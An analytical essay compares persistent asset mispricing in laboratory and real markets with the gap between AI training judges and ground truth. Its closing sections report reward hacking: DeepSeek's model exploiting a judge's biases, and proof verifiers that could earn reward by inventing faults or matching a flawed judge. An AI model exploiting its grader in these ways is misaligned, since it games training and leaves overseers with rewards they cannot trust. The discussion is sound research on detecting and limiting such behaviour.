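Hirota and Sunder (2007), in *Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors*, tested what happens when traders never collect the dividend. They ran eleven sessions with a share that paid a single dividend at maturity. In the five long-horizon sessions, traders could hold the share until maturity. In the six short-horizon sessions, the market closed early and traders received a price instead of the dividend.

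Under the instructions for one short-horizon session, each investor started with ten shares and 10,000 points in cash. The dividend was due after period 30, but participants had signed up for two to three hours and could work out that the session would end long before then. Other participants, called predictors, forecast the average price in each period and earned more for closer forecasts. When the session ended, each share paid the average of the predictors' forecasts for the next period. The investors' payoff therefore depended on forecasts that were themselves based on the prices investors were paying.

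In the long-horizon sessions, prices generally converged to fundamental value. In one session, the price approached the fundamental value of 175 over 14 periods but fell below it in the last period, when a predictor who was not allowed to trade sold shares anyway. In the one exception, the price reached 320 although the highest possible dividend was 300. Hirota and Sunder suspect that some participants had misunderstood the share. One of these participants later sold at a price of 1, having forgotten that a dividend was coming.

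In the short-horizon sessions, the dividend no longer determined the price, which could settle almost anywhere. In one session, the average forecast stayed around 83 almost throughout. In another, a bubble raised average earnings to $138 per person for three hours, and Hirota and Sunder changed the payment rule in later sessions to protect their budget. At ten shares each and 1.5 cents a point, $138 is very roughly 900 points a share.

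In their regressions, the distance between the price and the highest dividend also mattered in long-horizon sessions, while in short-horizon sessions it was how far the price had departed from the earlier forecast. The long-horizon result is weaker, with a p-value of about 0.06 once the regression allows for differences between sessions.

In the short-horizon sessions, a share paid the average forecast, so Hirota and Sunder considered whether that forecast could count as the fundamental value. They rejected this because the forecast depends on how investors and predictors behave. A majority vote among a model's own answers fails as ground truth for the same reason. The session with a steady price of 83 also shows that a stable price, like a stable reward, is not evidence of accuracy.

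The number of dividends does not explain these results. Traders in the classic design receive 15 dividends and still produce bubbles, while Hirota and Sunder's long-horizon traders received one and mostly priced the share correctly. Other experiments, including the one in *Asset bubbles without dividends* (Oechssler, Schmidt and Schnedler, 2007), paid no dividends.

Later experiments varied the horizon in finer steps. *Investment Horizons and Price Indeterminacy in Financial Markets* (Hirota, Huber and colleagues, 2015) used overlapping generations of traders, with each generation having to sell to the next. An asset that matures after twelve periods passes between generations twice if each generation holds it for four periods, and eleven times if each holds it for one. For a given maturity, prices deviated more from fundamental value when holding periods were shorter and there were more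 transfers.

In a follow-up, *Speculation and Price Indeterminacy in Financial Markets*, Hirota, Huber and colleagues (2018) mixed investors who collected dividends with speculators who could earn only from price changes. When only speculators were present, prices were more volatile and further from fundamental value, and the mispricing increased with the number of transfers left before maturity. Speculation pushed prices up when traders had plenty of money and down when they had little.

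Sunder, Hirota and colleagues explain these results by how traders reason. The last owner of an asset can value it by its dividend, and the owner before that can value it by what the last owner will pay. This reasoning extends back to the present only if each trader trusts all later traders to reason the same way, and every extra transfer adds another person who might reason differently.

### Forecasts that nearly come true

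In another kind of experiment, participants only forecast prices and a computer does the trading. This makes it possible to calculate how strongly fundamental value pulls on the price. In the model that Bao and colleagues use, the price is

(average forecast of the next price + average dividend)/(1 + r),

where r is the interest rate. If r is 5 percent and the average dividend is 3, the fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. If everyone expects a price of 100, the price is 103/1.05, or about 98. The forecasters are wrong by only 2 points and score well, although the price is more than 60 percent too high. Fundamental value has a weight of r/(1 + r) in the price, here just under 5 percent, and people's forecasts make up the rest.

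Hommes and three co-authors ran such a market in 2008, with six people in each group and 50 periods. Participants knew the interest rate and the average dividend, so they could have calculated the fundamental value of 60. But five of the six groups produced large bubbles, with prices up to fifteen times that value. Prices stopped rising and fell only when forecasts hit the software's ceiling of 1,000.

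Bao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 21 to 32 people per market to see whether individual errors would cancel out in a larger group. Bubbles appeared in six of seven markets and formed faster than in the small groups. The participants could not see one another's forecasts, but they all saw the same past prices and extended the same trend. Prices became so unstable that most participants forecast badly and earned very little.

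How prices behave depends heavily on the direction of the feedback. Bao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a high forecast lowered the price, as can happen when producers who expect a high price bring more goods to market. Prices in that experiment quickly settled at 60. Majority voting in training is like the asset markets, where the feedback runs the other way and a high forecast raises the price.

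*Coordination of Expectations in Asset Pricing Experiments* (Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier experiment that strengthened the pull towards fundamental value by adding a small fraction of computer traders who always traded on it. Prices still differed significantly from fundamental value, and in some groups they converged to it slowly. There were no bubbles like those in the 2008 experiment. But the 2005 experiment also capped forecasts at 100, which would have prevented such bubbles by itself, so comparing the two experiments can't show how much the computer traders helped to prevent them.

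The pricing model gives some idea of how many computer traders a market would need. As an illustration, suppose that every person expects the last price change to continue at γ times its size, and that computer traders, who always expect the fundamental value, make up a share n of the average forecast. Price swings then die out only if n is greater than

1 − (1 + r)/γ.

With r at 5 percent, the minimum share of computer traders is about 5 percent if γ is 1.1, 19 percent if γ is 1.3, and 30 percent if γ is 1.5. If γ is below 1.05, the market needs none. How much correction the market needs therefore depends on how strongly the other traders amplify errors, as in the earlier calculation of how far apart checks can be.

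### How many long-horizon forecasters are enough

Evans, Hommes and colleagues (2022) come closest to measuring a dose-response relationship in *Are long-horizon expectations (de-)stabilizing*. They recruited 240 people in Amsterdam and put them in groups of ten. Each group traded chickens that laid a fixed number of eggs per period and had a 5 percent chance per period of dying of bird flu. A chicken that lays two eggs per period is worth 0.95 × 2/0.05 = 38 eggs. The participants knew the laying rate and the risk of death, but nobody told them the chicken's value.

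Some participants forecast the price one period ahead, while others forecast the average price over the next ten periods. A computer traded for each of them based on their forecast. Evans and colleagues varied the share of ten-period forecasters from 0 to 100 percent. Traders with a longer horizon rely less on the resale price, so a larger share of them gives fundamental value more weight. If everyone expects a price 10 eggs above value, the actual price is 9.5 eggs too high when all participants forecast one period ahead and about 7.5 when all forecast ten.

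In the table, mispricing is the average distance between price and fundamental value, as a percentage of that value. A market counts as moving towards value if its estimated long-run price is closer to value than its estimated starting price is.

| Share of ten-period forecasters | Weight of fundamental value in the price | Mispricing, compared with 0% | Markets moving towards value |
|---|---|---|---|
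| 0% | 5% | | Fewer than half |
| 30% | 14% | 45 points lower | Fewer than two thirds |
| 50% | 18% | 58 points lower | Most |
| 100% | 25% | 56 points lower | All but one |

Raising the share of long-horizon forecasters from zero to 30 percent removed most of the mispricing, and going from 50 to 100 percent brought no further significant gain. Evans and colleagues conclude that a modest share is enough to stabilise a market. That conclusion is fair for a 50 percent share, but at 30 percent more than a third of the markets still failed to move towards fundamental value.

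The ten-period forecasters helped without being experts who knew the truth. They disagreed with one another far more than the one-period forecasters did, and they had to wait ten periods to learn how well they had done. They helped partly because the trading rule gave more weight to fundamental value and partly because the longer task changed how people made forecasts, though the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. More than half of the one-period forecasters followed trends, while more than a third of the ten-period forecasters adjusted their previous forecast part of the way towards the latest price. The same difference appeared when both kinds of forecaster shared a market.

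Participants earned about the same in all four versions, whether Evans and colleagues paid them for accurate forecasts or for the eggs they consumed, so their earnings gave them little sign that a market was far from value. Practice did not help either. Each group played several markets in a row, and in three of the six groups with only one-period forecasters, errors tended to grow from one market to the next. In repeated versions of the classic 15-period design, by contrast, large bubbles disappear as the same traders gain experience, possibly because they trade through the asset's whole life and see what it finally paid.

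### A cue in the first period

Kirchler, Huber and Stöckl argued in 2012 that the classic bubbles come mostly from confusion. The asset's fundamental value falls after every dividend, but many participants thought it stayed the same. When they kept the value constant, bubbles almost vanished. Bubbles also shrank when they called the asset a share in a gold mine that was running out.

Baghestanian and Walker, in *Thar She Blows Again* (2014), noticed another possible cause in the software. During the first period, the price chart started at the fundamental value and returned to it after every trade. They repeated the constant-value experiment in Frankfurt with and without this feature. The asset was worth 50 throughout. In each of ten periods, it paid or cost its owner 5 with equal probability, and the experimenters bought back every share for 50 at the end. In two further versions, the chart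 started at 90 or at 10. The table gives the average distance between price and value over a session.

| Starting point of the chart in period 1 | Sessions | Median mispricing | Worst session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, the fundamental value | 6 | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| None | 6 | 8.7% | 92.3% |
| 90 | 5 | 18.3% | 145.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 9.5% | 107.8% |

When the chart started at 50, prices stayed close to value in every session, as Kirchler and colleagues had found. Without the chart, two of six sessions produced large bubbles, so the earlier finding that a constant value prevents bubbles held up only partly. When the chart started at 90, prices averaged 87 in the first period and usually took a long time to fall. When it started at 10, prices in four of five sessions began below 50 and later rose above 50.

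The evidence that the cue affects mispricing is suggestive but not strong. The difference in mispricing between sessions with and without the cue has a p-value of 0.09 over all ten periods. The p-value falls below 0.05 only for the first six periods, which Baghestanian and Walker chose after seeing that the price paths differed most early on. Even without the cue, four of the six sessions had no large bubble.

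They also reanalysed the trading data from the 2012 experiments. If the versions with fewer bubbles had reduced confusion, more people should have traded on fundamental value in them. The share who did so was between 21 and 28 percent in all five versions, with no significant differences. This counts against the confusion explanation, although the method sorts people into types using only ten periods.

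A single cue may have been enough because the correct price never changed and every share was certain to pay 50 at the end. A judge fitted once before training is in a similar position only while the model keeps producing the kinds of answers the judge was fitted on. Wrong starting points can also last. In the chicken markets, the estimated starting price correlated at 0.66 with the price late in the previous market, even though the chickens in the two markets had different values.

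### How far the comparison reaches

These experiments are small. Most versions had only five or six market groups, and each group counts as a single observation because people in the same market influence one another. Participants were mostly students and earned about €15 on average in Frankfurt and €23 in Amsterdam for sessions of roughly one and a half to two hours.

People also form expectations differently from a model in training. They extend trends, remember earlier markets and sometimes act on their own view of what is going wrong. Some of the Amsterdam participants said they had tried to bring the price down because they were earning little during a bubble. A training update involves no such deliberate correction. The share of long-horizon forecasters that stabilised the chicken markets is therefore not an estimate of a safe check rate.

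A closer test would pay traders the true dividend with a small known probability and the market's own forecast otherwise. Hirota and Sunder describe a variation of this kind in a footnote but did not run it. If the asset pays V with probability q and the price P otherwise, a fair price must satisfy P = qV + (1 − q)P. In theory, any q above zero is enough to make the fair price equal V. But if q is 5 percent and everyone expects a price 10 points too high, a fair price is still 9.5 points too high. That pull towards V is as weak as in the chicken markets with only one-period forecasters, fewer than half of which moved towards fundamental value.

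## Real markets: how long known mispricings last

Outside the laboratory, it is rarely possible to prove that a security is mispriced. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) focuses on an exception, in which two securities entitle their owners to the same payments. They should have the same price, whatever those payments turn out to be. If the prices differ, at least one must be wrong, but the difference doesn't show which, just as a contradiction between a model's answers doesn't show which answer is wrong. Economists have followed several such pairs for months or decades, often long after newspapers had pointed out the error.

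### Twin shares that owners could not exchange

Royal Dutch Petroleum of the Netherlands and Shell Transport and Trading of Britain combined their businesses in 1907 but kept separate shares. Royal Dutch received 60 percent of the joint income and Shell 40 percent, so Royal Dutch's shares together should have been worth 1.5 times as much as Shell's. *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies* (de Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk, 2009) reports that prices differed from this ratio by about 10 percent on average between 1980 and 2002. Converted from the paper's logarithms to ordinary percentages, the gap ranged from Royal Dutch being about 30 percent too cheap relative to Shell to its being about 22 percent too expensive.

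Both shares were easy to buy, sell and borrow, so de Jong and colleagues looked for explanations other than mispricing. Versions of both shares traded in the United States, in dollars and at the same hours, and the gap there was nearly identical, so currencies and time zones can't explain it. A large change in British dividend tax had no significant effect on the gaps, and lawyers and regulators had found no weakness in the contracts between such companies. *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?* (Froot and Dabora, 1998) suggests that investors' moods differ between countries, or that frictions such as agency problems keep markets separate. In its data, a share became more expensive relative to its twin when prices rose in the market where it traded most.

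An arbitrageur could buy the cheaper twin and sell the other short, but could not exchange one for the other. The trade paid off only if the prices converged, and they had no deadline for doing so. In January 1980, one of the two shares of Unilever, another Anglo-Dutch pair, was about 10 percent too cheap relative to its twin. By August 1981 it was 32 percent too cheap, and the gap did not shrink to 5 percent until May 1983. A trader who spotted the mispricing at the start had to bear losses as the gap widened and wait more than three years to profit.

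De Jong and colleagues calculated what such trades would have earned on all twelve pairs that had existed for at least a year. In the version below, the trader opens a position when the gap passes 10 percent and closes it when the gap falls to 5 percent, or sooner if a time limit runs out. The results allow for trading costs.

| Longest wait | Trades | Trades that lost money | Worst loss, as a share of capital |
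|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 288 | 49% | 23.5% |
| 3 months | 184 | 31% | about 23% |
| 1 year | 127 | 9% | 16.5% |
| No limit | 112 | 0% | None |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because a trade that ends only after the gap has shrunk by half will nearly always make money, and the study leaves out trades that were still open when its data ended. The data ended in early October 2002 or, for pairs that had announced a merger by then, 20 trading days before the announcement. The longest completed trade took about five years, or almost nine under a stricter rule that waited for the gap to fall to 1 percent. Still, the difference between the rows is large, and it comes entirely from how long the trader could wait. Spreading the money over several pairs would have given only partial protection, because the gaps often moved together. The correlation between the Royal Dutch/Shell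 and Unilever gaps was 0.86.

Six of the twelve pairs announced during the sample period that they would merge their shares. At Dexia, a French and Belgian bank, the price gap fell from 9.2 to 0.1 percent in one day, although the two shares traded separately for another ten weeks. At the insurer Zürich, it fell from 8.3 to 0.3 percent in two days, six months before the merger. Two other pairs' gaps closed within a day. The last two pairs' gaps closed only partly, and what remained was in the direction that special payments to some shareholders would produce. Royal Dutch and Shell merged their shares in 2005, after 98 years.

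So the correction came from the companies' managers, who could merge the two shares into one. *An Event Study of Announcements of DLC Unifications* (2003) notes that a merging pair typically moves its main listing to the market where its shares are more expensive, and suggests that this is a kind of arbitrage. When shareholders can convert the shares themselves, the price gaps stay small. De Jong and colleagues cite evidence that an ordinary company's shares on two exchanges typically differ in price by less than 1 percent.

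### A parent company worth less than its subsidiary

On March 2, 2000, 3Com, a seller of network equipment, sold about 5 percent of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers. It planned to give the other 95 percent to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed that day at $95.06. The Palm shares that came with one 3Com share were therefore worth

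1.525 × $95.06 = $144.97.

A 3Com share also carried more than $10 in cash and securities and a claim on a profitable business, so it should have cost over $155. It closed at $81.81. Buyers were in effect valuing the rest of 3Com at $81.81 − $144.97, or about minus $63 a share, which is minus $22 billion across all shares. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* explained the mispricing the next day, but it lasted for 47 trading days.

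Lamont and Thaler blame the cost of selling short, because Palm shares were hard to borrow. 3Com held 95 percent of them and did not lend any, and many of the institutions that held the rest had agreed not to lend theirs straight away. The prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, give an idea of the cost. On March 17, Palm traded at $55.25, but a trader using options to bet against it until November effectively sold at only $39.12. It would therefore have been worth paying up to 29 percent of Palm's share price to borrow the shares for those eight months. With Palm valued at $39.12 a share, the rest of 3Com was worth slightly more than nothing.

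More shares gradually became available to borrow. Traders had sold short 19 percent of Palm's publicly traded shares at the first reporting date, 45 percent a month later, and 148 percent by July. The figure can exceed 100 percent because a buyer can lend out a share that somebody else has already borrowed. But the gap ended the day after 3Com announced the US tax authority's approval of the plan and set a date for distributing the shares, when the value of the rest of 3Com became positive.

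Lamont and Thaler examined 18 companies that had sold a small part of a subsidiary and promised to distribute the rest, and found clear pricing errors like Palm's in six. One error lasted two days and the others between 47 and 132 trading days. On paper, buying the parent and shorting the subsidiary earned an average of 30 percent by the time the company announced the distribution date or, in one case, a takeover. Lamont and Thaler warn that few people could have made this trade in practice.

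### Arbitrageurs who were right and still lost

*Limited Arbitrage in Equity Markets* (Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford, 2002) uses a larger sample, which includes companies that had not promised to distribute anything. It covers 82 cases between 1985 and 2000 in which a company was worth less than its stake in a subsidiary. In about 30 percent of them, the link between the two companies broke before the mispricing was corrected, usually because of a takeover. In 1999, for example, Cordant Technologies offered to buy the rest of its subsidiary Howmet, and an arbitrageur who had shorted Howmet would have lost 25 percent in one day. Cases lasted from one day to 2,796 days, with a median of 92, counting both those that ended in a correction and those that ended in a broken link.

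Arbitrageurs could lose money even when the prices converged. In December 1998, the retailer Creative Computers sold 20 percent of Ubid, its online auction business, and said it would distribute the rest after at least six months, which it did on June 7, 1999. Mitchell and colleagues calculated what would have happened to a trader who bought Creative Computers and shorted Ubid on December 9 with the smallest deposit the rules allowed. The trader would have expected a profit of about 45 percent. The last column applies the paper's percentages to an initial $100.

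| Date | Market value of the rest of Creative Computers | Change in the trader's money | Left of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 9 | −$28 million | | $100.00 |
| December 18 | −$94 million | −26% | $74.00 |
| December 21 | −$254 million | −84% | $11.84 |
| December 22 | −$505 million | −91% | $1.07 |
| December 23 | −$766 million | −63% | $0.39 |
| June 7 | Ubid shares distributed | +150% | $0.99 |

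As the gap widened, the broker demanded more money, and the trader had to close most of the position at the worst prices. Shleifer and Vishny's model predicts this pattern, although here the exchange's deposit rules, not nervous investors, shrank the fund. A larger deposit at the start would have prevented the forced sales but tied up more money. Across the sample, traders who set aside enough to avoid all of the broker's demands would have earned barely more than they would have from a riskless investment. A trader who held these positions alongside many others would have needed less protection.

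A firm's own managers, as well as outside investors, can withdraw money from a losing trade. *Slow Moving Capital*, by Mitchell, Pedersen and Pulvino, studies three episodes in which specialised arbitrageurs lost a lot of money and had to sell what they would normally have bought. Prices took months to recover. Large multi-strategy hedge funds with money to spare could have stepped in, and as a group they did buy more, but many of them sold. The paper's explanation is that managers elsewhere in the firm could not tell whether a trading desk's losses came from a good trade or a bad one. This supports the earlier argument that a laboratory's own managers may cut back checks that produce disappointing results, even without outside investors.

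### Funds without an exit and contracts that always settle

A closed-end fund owns a portfolio of securities and has a fixed number of shares, which investors can sell to other people but cannot redeem from the fund for their part of the portfolio. Lamont and Thaler note that such funds often trade at substantial discounts or premiums. If a fund owns $100 of securities per share and its shares sell for $85, an arbitrageur can buy the shares and short the securities, but the discount may first grow to $25, and nothing forces it to shrink. Part of a discount may also be justified, since the fund's managers charge fees. Discounts usually narrow when a fund announces that it will open, which means that it has a settling date, as the merging twins did, after which investors can redeem their shares at the value of the portfolio.

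In currency markets, by contrast, every contract has a settling date, but a pricing gap has persisted anyway. Suppose that a dollar buys 100 yen, and that one-year interest rates are 2 percent in dollars and zero in yen. A bank that keeps $100 in dollars has $102 after a year. It could instead change the money into yen and agree today on the rate for changing it back in a year. At an agreed rate of 97.75 yen to the dollar, it ends up with $102.30. Anyone who can borrow $100 at 2 percent can make 30 cents this way with almost no risk. The rule that no such profit should exist is called covered interest parity.

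Du, Tepper and Verdelhan showed in 2018 that large deviations from this rule had persisted since the 2008 financial crisis, and that neither trading costs nor default risk explained them. The gaps were especially large on contracts that spanned the end of a quarter, when many banks report the size of their balance sheets. Rules introduced after the crisis require banks to hold capital against their total assets, even nearly riskless ones, so each of these trades has a cost for the bank. The quarter-end pattern is good evidence that this cost matters, because little else about the trade changes on that date.

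### Hedge funds that joined the bubble

Nobody could calculate the fundamental value of technology shares around 2000 as exactly as that of the twins or 3Com, but the episode shows what some of the best-informed traders did while prices were rising. The Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to their companies' sales quadrupled in about two years, peaked in March 2000, and lost more than half of that gain by the end of the year.

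Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined the quarterly reports of 53 hedge-fund managers and found that, as a group, they had bet on these shares rather than against them. At the peak, the shares made up 31 percent of the managers' stock holdings, compared with 21 percent of the whole market. The reports leave out short positions, which could have offset these holdings, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also examined how the funds' returns moved with technology prices. They found no sign of such an offset.

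The managers seem to have known that the shares were overpriced. They tended to sell a share before its price collapsed and switch to others that were still rising. Their technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5 percent a quarter, while their other holdings did not do unusually well. This matches the theory that informed traders stay in a bubble until they expect others to leave.

Opposing the bubble early was expensive. An executive at Soros Fund Management admitted the firm had been "too early in calling the bursting of the internet bubble" in 1999. In one quarter of that year, the managers in the sample raised the share of these stocks in their portfolios from 16 to 29 percent. Tiger Management, which had the least exposure to technology among the large managers, closed before the crash.

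Brunnermeier and Nagel describe their work as a clinical study rather than a formal test. The funds held only about 0.3 percent of all US shares, so they might not have stopped the bubble even if they had tried. The study does show that people who know about an error and have the means to bet against it do not always do so.

### Cost, settling dates and risk

The table compares the cases in which two prices should have matched.

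| Case | Size of the gap | How long it lasted | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's shares on two exchanges | Typically under 1% | Little time | Small trading costs |
| Royal Dutch/Shell | 10% on average, 30% at worst | On and off for decades | No settling date |
| 3Com/Palm | 3Com at least 44% too cheap | 47 trading days | Cost of borrowing shares, uncertain date |
| Closed-end funds | Varies | Often until the fund opens | No settling date |
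| Currency contracts | Tenths of a percent a year | Years after 2008 | Cost to banks of each trade |

A simple calculation helps to separate cost from waiting time. If it costs a share h of the position per year to hold a trade, and the prices will meet in T years, the trade is worth making only if the gap is larger than about

h × T.

De Jong and colleagues assumed that borrowing shares costs 2 percent a year. At that rate, a gap of 10 percent covers the cost of borrowing for five years. If the prices have to meet in three months, any gap above 0.5 percent is worth correcting. The error that can survive is therefore twenty times larger with the five-year wait. When there is no settling date, nobody knows how long the wait will be, and a trader who fears a long one may ignore even a large gap.

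The merging twins come closest to an experiment. The announcement barely changed the cost of borrowing the shares and did not change the companies' income. It changed only the waiting time, from unknown to a few months, and most of the gaps disappeared within two days. Among these cases, the lack of a settling date is therefore the best predictor of how long an error lasts. The evidence is limited because there were only six mergers and their managers chose when to announce them.

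The cost of trading against an error predicts its size better than its duration. For Palm, that cost was very high and traders knew roughly when the error would end. The error was enormous but brief. The currency gaps show that a cost can also keep an error going for years if traders have to pay it again on every new trade. Such an error stays about as large as the cost, which was a fraction of a percent in the currency market.

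Palm is also the case on which the researchers differ most. Lamont and Thaler see borrowing costs as the main obstacle. Mitchell and colleagues found that prices corrected quickly when a company received tax approval or named a date, even though no more shares had become available to borrow, which points to uncertainty about the outcome. Lamont and Thaler accept that some arbitrageurs may have been unwilling to take this risk, so the disagreement is about how much each obstacle contributed.

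Risk is the hardest of the three to rank because it depends on the other two. The twin-share trades were about 50% more volatile than the US stock market, although the two shares were claims on the same income. Almost all of that risk came from the chance that the gap would widen before it closed. A settling date removes this risk for a trader who can hold the position until then. The trader in Ubid ran out of money within two weeks of starting, almost six months before the distribution, so the date did not help.

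For training, these cases suggest that an outcome with a firm date, such as a scheduled test on real users' tasks, is a better safeguard than one that may arrive at any time. Traders correct a price today because they can foresee a settlement in six months, but a training update uses only rewards already given, so a check planned for next month does not affect the learned standard in the meantime. A fixed date can instead change how the people in charge behave, because a team that must publish a true score in June has a reason to correct its judge before then.

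### Objections to this explanation

These examples are famous partly because they lasted. Traders correct many other errors within seconds, and those rarely get written about. Lamont and Thaler say that one case in three may overstate how common such errors are, because companies may prefer to sell part of a subsidiary when its shares are overpriced, and most of the sample comes from a boom. They say it may also be an underestimate, because the test catches only errors so extreme that the rest of the parent company appears to have negative value.

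Two studies are less open to this objection. De Jong and colleagues included every twin company that met their age requirement, whether or not its prices were wrong, and each company's average gap was between 4 and 12 percent. Gromb and Vayanos describe a study by Coval and Stafford of shares that mutual funds sold in a hurry because their customers were withdrawing money, so a share didn't have to be famous to be included. These shares fell by 7.9 percent more than expected over about two quarters. They recovered slowly, regaining 6.1 percent in the following year and 9.7 percent within 18 months.

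Other critics argue that such gaps are fair compensation for arbitrageurs' costs and risks, not errors. Jayanth Varma, a professor who blogs about financial markets, summarises one such argument about Palm. 3Com seems to have been priced correctly if its stake in Palm is valued at the price for later delivery that options implied, instead of at Palm's current share price. The current price was higher because owners could earn money by lending out their shares.

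Lamont and Thaler reply that somebody always has to own the shares without lending them. At the peak, such owners held about $2.5 billion of Palm shares. In mid-March they could have used options to get the same exposure until November for 23 percent less. So the critics may be right that arbitrageurs left no easy profit, even though the share price was badly wrong for the people who paid it. Similarly, a laboratory may have good reasons not to pay for more checks, but those reasons do not make the judge's grades more accurate.

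*The Limits of the Limits of Arbitrage* (Brav, Heaton and Li, 2010) tests the theory most directly. If risk deters arbitrageurs, mispricing should be worse among shares with large company-specific price swings, which traders cannot hedge. Brav and colleagues found strong support for this among overvalued shares but none among undervalued ones, such as those of companies with unexpectedly good earnings. Risk therefore can't be the whole explanation, because it should deter buyers of undervalued shares too.

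Stambaugh, Yu and Yuan (2015), in *Arbitrage Asymmetry and the Idiosyncratic Volatility Puzzle*, offer a reason for the difference. Many investors find it easier to buy than to sell short, so more of them correct prices that are too low than prices that are too high. Using a combination of eleven known pricing anomalies, they found signs that risk also deters investors from correcting undervaluation, though the effect was weaker than for overvaluation. The two studies therefore agree about overpriced shares but not about underpriced ones. Overpriced shares are more relevant to training, where a judge's errors are usually grades that are too high.

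De Jong and colleagues also found that trades that started from a larger gap earned more, which suggests that prices moved back faster when they were further from the correct ratio. Shleifer and Vishny's extreme case, in which arbitrageurs do the least when the error is largest, may describe crises such as the one in Ubid better than ordinary years.

*How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes small short sellers who get around these obstacles by spending heavily to investigate overvalued companies and then publishing their evidence. They have too little money to move the price themselves, and the shares are often very hard to borrow, but publication corrects the overpricing because other investors find the evidence credible. This method takes far less money than holding a trade until the price corrects, but it works only if the people who can act on the evidence see it and believe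 it.

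## What laboratories report, and what checks cost them

Some of the most detailed public descriptions of how laboratories choose where to use ground-truth checks come from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies that also publish their models' weights. Both use true grades when a program can check the answer. For everything else they rely on judges, and they have tried several ways to keep those judges accurate.

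### Where truth enters

DeepSeek was the most cautious with R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, describes the stages of R1's training. DeepSeek first trained a trial version, R1-Zero, using only rules that compared final answers with a key, ran code and checked the format. It avoided learned reward models because it expected the model to learn to exploit them over a long run. R1's own reinforcement learning also began with rules alone. DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last few hundred steps of the final stage.

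*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains this caution. DeepSeek saw detachment when it trained with the helpfulness reward model. The model exploited the judge's biases, which made its performance on complex reasoning worse. DeepSeek then limited how long the model learned from the judge, which limits how far a gap can grow even if nobody checks the judge in the meantime.

Moonshot tried to keep the judge accurate instead. In training Kimi K2, released in mid-2025, it used programs to grade mathematics, logic and code. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model judged its own answers by comparing them in pairs, following written criteria. Moonshot kept updating this judge during the run with the model's latest answers to questions that programs could grade. If the judge preferred a wrong solution to a right one, the program's result could correct it. Moonshot meant these corrections to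 improve the judge's assessment of essays too. This is plausible for errors such as false claims or faulty reasoning, but checked answers in mathematics and code teach the judge little about the quality of a poem.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training the next version with rule-based rewards for tasks with verifiable solutions and language-model judges for general tasks. In coding and search tasks, Moonshot also added the judges' grades to the ground-truth grades, to reward qualities such as relevance and a suitable level of detail. It gave the judges several alternative sets of criteria to make them harder to exploit, though this helps less if the same model applies every set.

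Moonshot also used true grades in training K2.5 to decide when to limit the length of answers. A model can shorten its answers by giving up on hard problems. So in alternate phases of training, Moonshot withheld the reward from overlong answers only on problems where the model's measured accuracy was already above a threshold. In tests on an earlier model, this cut answer length by 25 to 30 percent with almost no loss of performance.

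DeepSeek has since moved much closer to self-grading. In its V4 models, released in 2026, the model in training also grades its own answers on tasks that are hard to verify. *DeepSeek V4* describes how the company trained the model to answer and to grade at the same time, using written criteria and "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The company still used rules and tests to grade tasks that are easy to verify. It trained separate specialist models this way, then trained the final model to imitate more than ten of them. This last stage replaced a round of reinforcement learning, so the final model could pick up a specialist's mistaken habits without its answers being graded again.

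The table compares these models with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs.

| Model | Where ground truth entered | What a judge graded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Every answer | Nothing |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning tasks | Helpfulness and safety, near the end |
| Kimi K2 | Tasks with checkable answers, which also corrected the critic | Writing and open-ended questions |
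| Kimi K2.5 | Tasks with checkable answers | General tasks, and the quality of some checked answers |
| DeepSeek V4 | Easily verified tasks, and a few human labels for the judge | Tasks that are hard to verify |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert scores in the earlier rounds, then quality checks | Every proof |

Most of these models had a check rate near 100 percent on some tasks and near zero on others. The published descriptions don't give each group's share of the training, so nobody outside the companies can calculate an average rate.

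### Replacing the experts who grade proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest example of a laboratory reducing its ground-truth checks as training went on. A key with final answers can't be used to grade a proof, because every step has to be right. The laboratory therefore trained a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. It collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample of them. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematician's.

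Under this reward, a verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's reports, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, to decide whether the reported faults were real. After they added the meta-verifier's grades to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the reports, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for proofs stayed equally accurate. Because training rewarded the verifier for raising those grades, the increase may partly reflect a judge–truth gap.

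The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them. Its reward was

0.76 × (the proof's score) + 0.24 × (the quality of the self-assessment).

If a model's proof deserves a 0, the model gets a reward of 0.24 for grading it 0 and describing its faults correctly, and nothing for grading it 1. If the proof deserves 0.5, the reward is 0.62 for an accurate grade and description, and at most 0.50 for a grade of 1. Reporting a fault therefore increases the reward, but only if the verifier can detect the fault. If the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof a 1, the model gets the highest reward by giving it a 1 too.

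As the proofs improved, their remaining faults became harder to find, and expert grading took longer. Shao and colleagues first used the verifier to point out possible faults to the experts, since confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. They then automated the confirmation. For each proof, the verifier wrote several independent reports, and the meta-verifier assessed every report of a fault several times. If enough of the reports that gave the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no reported fault held up, it got a 1. The program discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced human ones.

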